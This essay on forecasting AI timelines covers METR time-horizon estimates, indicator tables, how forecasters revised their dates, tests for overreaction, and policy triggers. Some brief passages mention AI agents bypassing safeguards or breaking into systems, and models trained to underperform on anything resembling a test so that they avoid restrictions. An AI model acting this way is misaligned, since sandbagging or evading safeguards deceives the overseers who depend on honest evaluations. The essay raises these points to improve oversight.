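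*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Cotra revised upward within two months. In mid-January 2026 she predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40. The best model at the time could do tasks of about five hours. In February METR estimated the figure for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. By early March her guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. Had she predicted only that AI would improve quickly, she could have counted the same result as a success.

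A forecast of a distant milestone should also include nearer milestones. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate steps would have been better. The post therefore tries to work out what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely to come true.

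### Indicators for 2027 to 2030

The table gives sample indicators. In the first row, task length starts at about eight hours in December 2026 and doubles every year under slow progress or every four months under rapid progress. The other expected readings are illustrative guesses, which a forecaster should replace with her own before the results come in.

| Indicator | Latest reading | End of 2027, slow | End of 2027, rapid | End of 2030, slow | End of 2030, rapid |
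|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software task AI completes unaided 80% of the time | 3 hours (May 2026) | 16 hours | 64 hours | 128 hours | Too long to measure |
| Share of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 35% (October 2026) | 45% | 75% | 65% | 95% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Over $100 billion (July 2026) | $200 billion | $500 billion | $400 billion | $3 trillion |
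| Yearly growth in American output per hour | No clear effect of AI yet | 2% | 2.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Published cases a year of AI agents bypassing safeguards or breaking into systems | At least 2, both at OpenAI (2026) | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The first two rows both measure task length, but they can give different results. Naam calculates that, for the same models, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A rapid reading in the first row and a slow one in the second would suggest that models were improving faster on benchmarks than at useful work. Incidents are the hardest to interpret, because the count will also rise if more people use agents or if companies start reporting more honestly.

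The forecaster should also decide in advance how much each result will change her estimate. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks the horizon has an 80% chance of exceeding 32 hours at the end of 2027 if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. A horizon above 32 hours should then raise her estimate of rapid progress to 63%, and a lower one should cut it to 10%.

Unfortunately, the measurement error could be larger than the difference she is looking for. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, enough to turn a slow 16 hours into 37. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. She would therefore do better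 to count doublings on a single version of the test, since an error that affects every model equally will cancel out. (It won't cancel if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.)

METR has already had to change its test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The first test they do find useful would be a good additional indicator, because it would show progress on work that a computer can't check.

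Task length may also stop being a useful measure. Cotra points out that people can rarely split a one-hour task among themselves but can usually split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks each. AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, but a forecaster who relies on the first row should still choose a replacement measure now, before knowing which one would favour their view.

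### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Few forecasters have recorded their revisions as fully as Kokotajlo and Lifland. In the first three rows below, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are milestones from their model.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
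|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | The team's first timelines models, which moved Kokotajlo a year later and Lifland a year earlier |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to those models, and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo: a discussion with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events were going more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the AI Futures Model |
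| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Mid-2030, from early 2032 | Time horizons were growing faster than expected, and Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, from about the end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The dates in this table are for different milestones, so they can't all be compared directly. Kokotajlo's November date of 2030 is for AGI, while his April date of mid-2028 is for an Automated Coder, which should arrive before AGI. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their AGI dates earlier by only about a year and a half. In August, Lifland and colleagues stated explicitly that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had previously been unclear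 about this, so part of the difference between April and August may come from the assumption.

Some of the reasons are also much better evidence about AI than others. METR's report provided new information about the world, whereas correcting a mistake in a model mostly shows that the earlier date was wrong. Both are good reasons to revise, but an outsider who never believed the faulty model has no reason to change their forecast because of the correction.

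The team used its score on *AI 2027* as evidence too. In the story, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At the 65% pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, only a month late. But the story had come out in early April, so events predicted to take five months had taken six, which is 83% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, events would be about a year behind by 2030, rather than a month.

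The delays to AGI timelines in 2025, which newspapers reported in early 2026, were small compared with the changes in previous years. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The team now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and some people think this latest change went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of those who changed their minds should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were going.

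### Learning or overreacting

Forecasters who could have predicted a revision months earlier were underreacting. A sound forecaster expects her possible revisions to average out to zero, though she may know which direction is more likely. The forecaster who gave rapid progress a 30% chance sees a 62% chance that she will drop to 10% and a 38% chance that she will rise to 63%. Weighted by their probabilities, these forecasts average about 30%, so she has no reason to move yet.

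By this standard, Lifland's early revisions look too small. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row between early 2025 and January 2026. Median dates are an imperfect guide, though, because they drift later whenever time passes without AGI. Someone who always gives AGI the same chance of arriving in the next year will move her median a year later every year, without making any mistake.

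Probabilities allow a more exact test of how well a forecaster revises. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A sound forecaster's movement should, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty, so if her forecast moves a lot, it should usually end up closer to 0% or 100% than it started.

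For example, the chance that two coin tosses both land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case has a 50% chance, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses removed.

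The rule follows from unpredictability. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The forecaster already knows *p*. If she can't predict the direction of her revision, *p* − *q* averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 40%, then to 30%, then to 60%. Her movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. On average, her uncertainty should fall by as much as she moved, but it rose by 0.08, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Her movement therefore exceeds the fall in her uncertainty by 0.14 − (−0.08) = 0.22, which looks like overreaction.

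But one path proves very little, because a sound forecaster who receives strong evidence for something she thought unlikely will produce the same pattern. If she rates 300 claims at 20% and 60 are true, as many as 100 could reach 60% at some point without any error, as long as those 100 include all 60 true ones. A path like hers could therefore be fairly common. For a sound forecaster who starts at 20%, the movement until the answer is known should average 0.16. Since movement can't be negative, the chance of it exceeding 3.2 is at most 5%. Hers is only 0.14. Augenblick and Rabin suggest averaging over many forecasts, and only when their total movement is at least 3, which would take more than twenty records like hers.

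She could get them from short-run questions. In a tournament with nearly 300 questions about world politics, Augenblick and Rabin found that more than 3,000 forecasters moved 20% more on average than their gain in certainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so a forecaster can learn about her own habits this way. (This wouldn't validate her views on long-run risk, which had almost no correlation with short-run accuracy in the XPT.)

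The test doesn't work on expected dates, because a sound forecaster could produce any series of them if the possible dates are spread widely enough. So it can't show that Kokotajlo overreacted when he moved his date from 2028 to 2030 and back. Forecasters who want others to be able to check them should publish the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035, at every update.

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found both errors in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). This is a particular problem for anyone who follows AI, because a new model or benchmark score appears every few weeks and strong evidence is rare. One remedy is to revise forecasts on fixed dates, as the AI Futures Project tries to do each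 quarter, and to make an exception only for something as informative as METR's report.

### Triggers for action

Officials can agree in advance to act on a particular observation, so that they don't have to reopen the argument about timelines after every revision. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require governments to rethink plans that assume AGI is far away.

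Even these triggers are less clear than they seem. Cotra notes that by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler, work that would have taken a person weeks or months, but that they did so imperfectly and from unusually exact specifications. One official could reasonably think that the first trigger had been met, while another could object that real projects don't come with such exact specifications.

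Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these. Instead, they want indicators to prompt regular reassessment. But this history shows how easily reassessment can turn into doing nothing. A good compromise would be a trigger that forces a decision. If AI reached the threshold, the ministry would have 60 days to publish what it will do, or why it will do nothing. A false alarm would lead to little more than some meetings, so the threshold can be fairly low.

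Companies may game a trigger. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. The mathematicians who wrote the problems for the FrontierMath benchmark didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of them. Both companies had an incentive to make their AI look strong, but if a high score brought restrictions, they would have an incentive to make it look weak. Secret questions and independent testers help more against inflated scores than against deliberately low ones, since a company could train its model to do badly on anything that looks like a test.

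Governments can also miss a trigger because they check too rarely or can't see inside the companies. If task length doubles every four months, a yearly test could find AI already at eight times the threshold. Outsiders have even less chance of noticing when AI automates half of AI research. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did negotiate the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to track automation in a standard format, but expect each to be reluctant to start alone. Governments could help by arranging for all the companies to share this information.

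Finally, someone may change the trigger without announcing it, even in good faith. In early 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. A model just above a threshold could have dropped below it without changing. Officials may also decide that a capability was never very important once AI has it. They can guard against such changes by publishing the exact test, its version and the threshold in advance, and by reporting results on the old and new versions for a year after any change.
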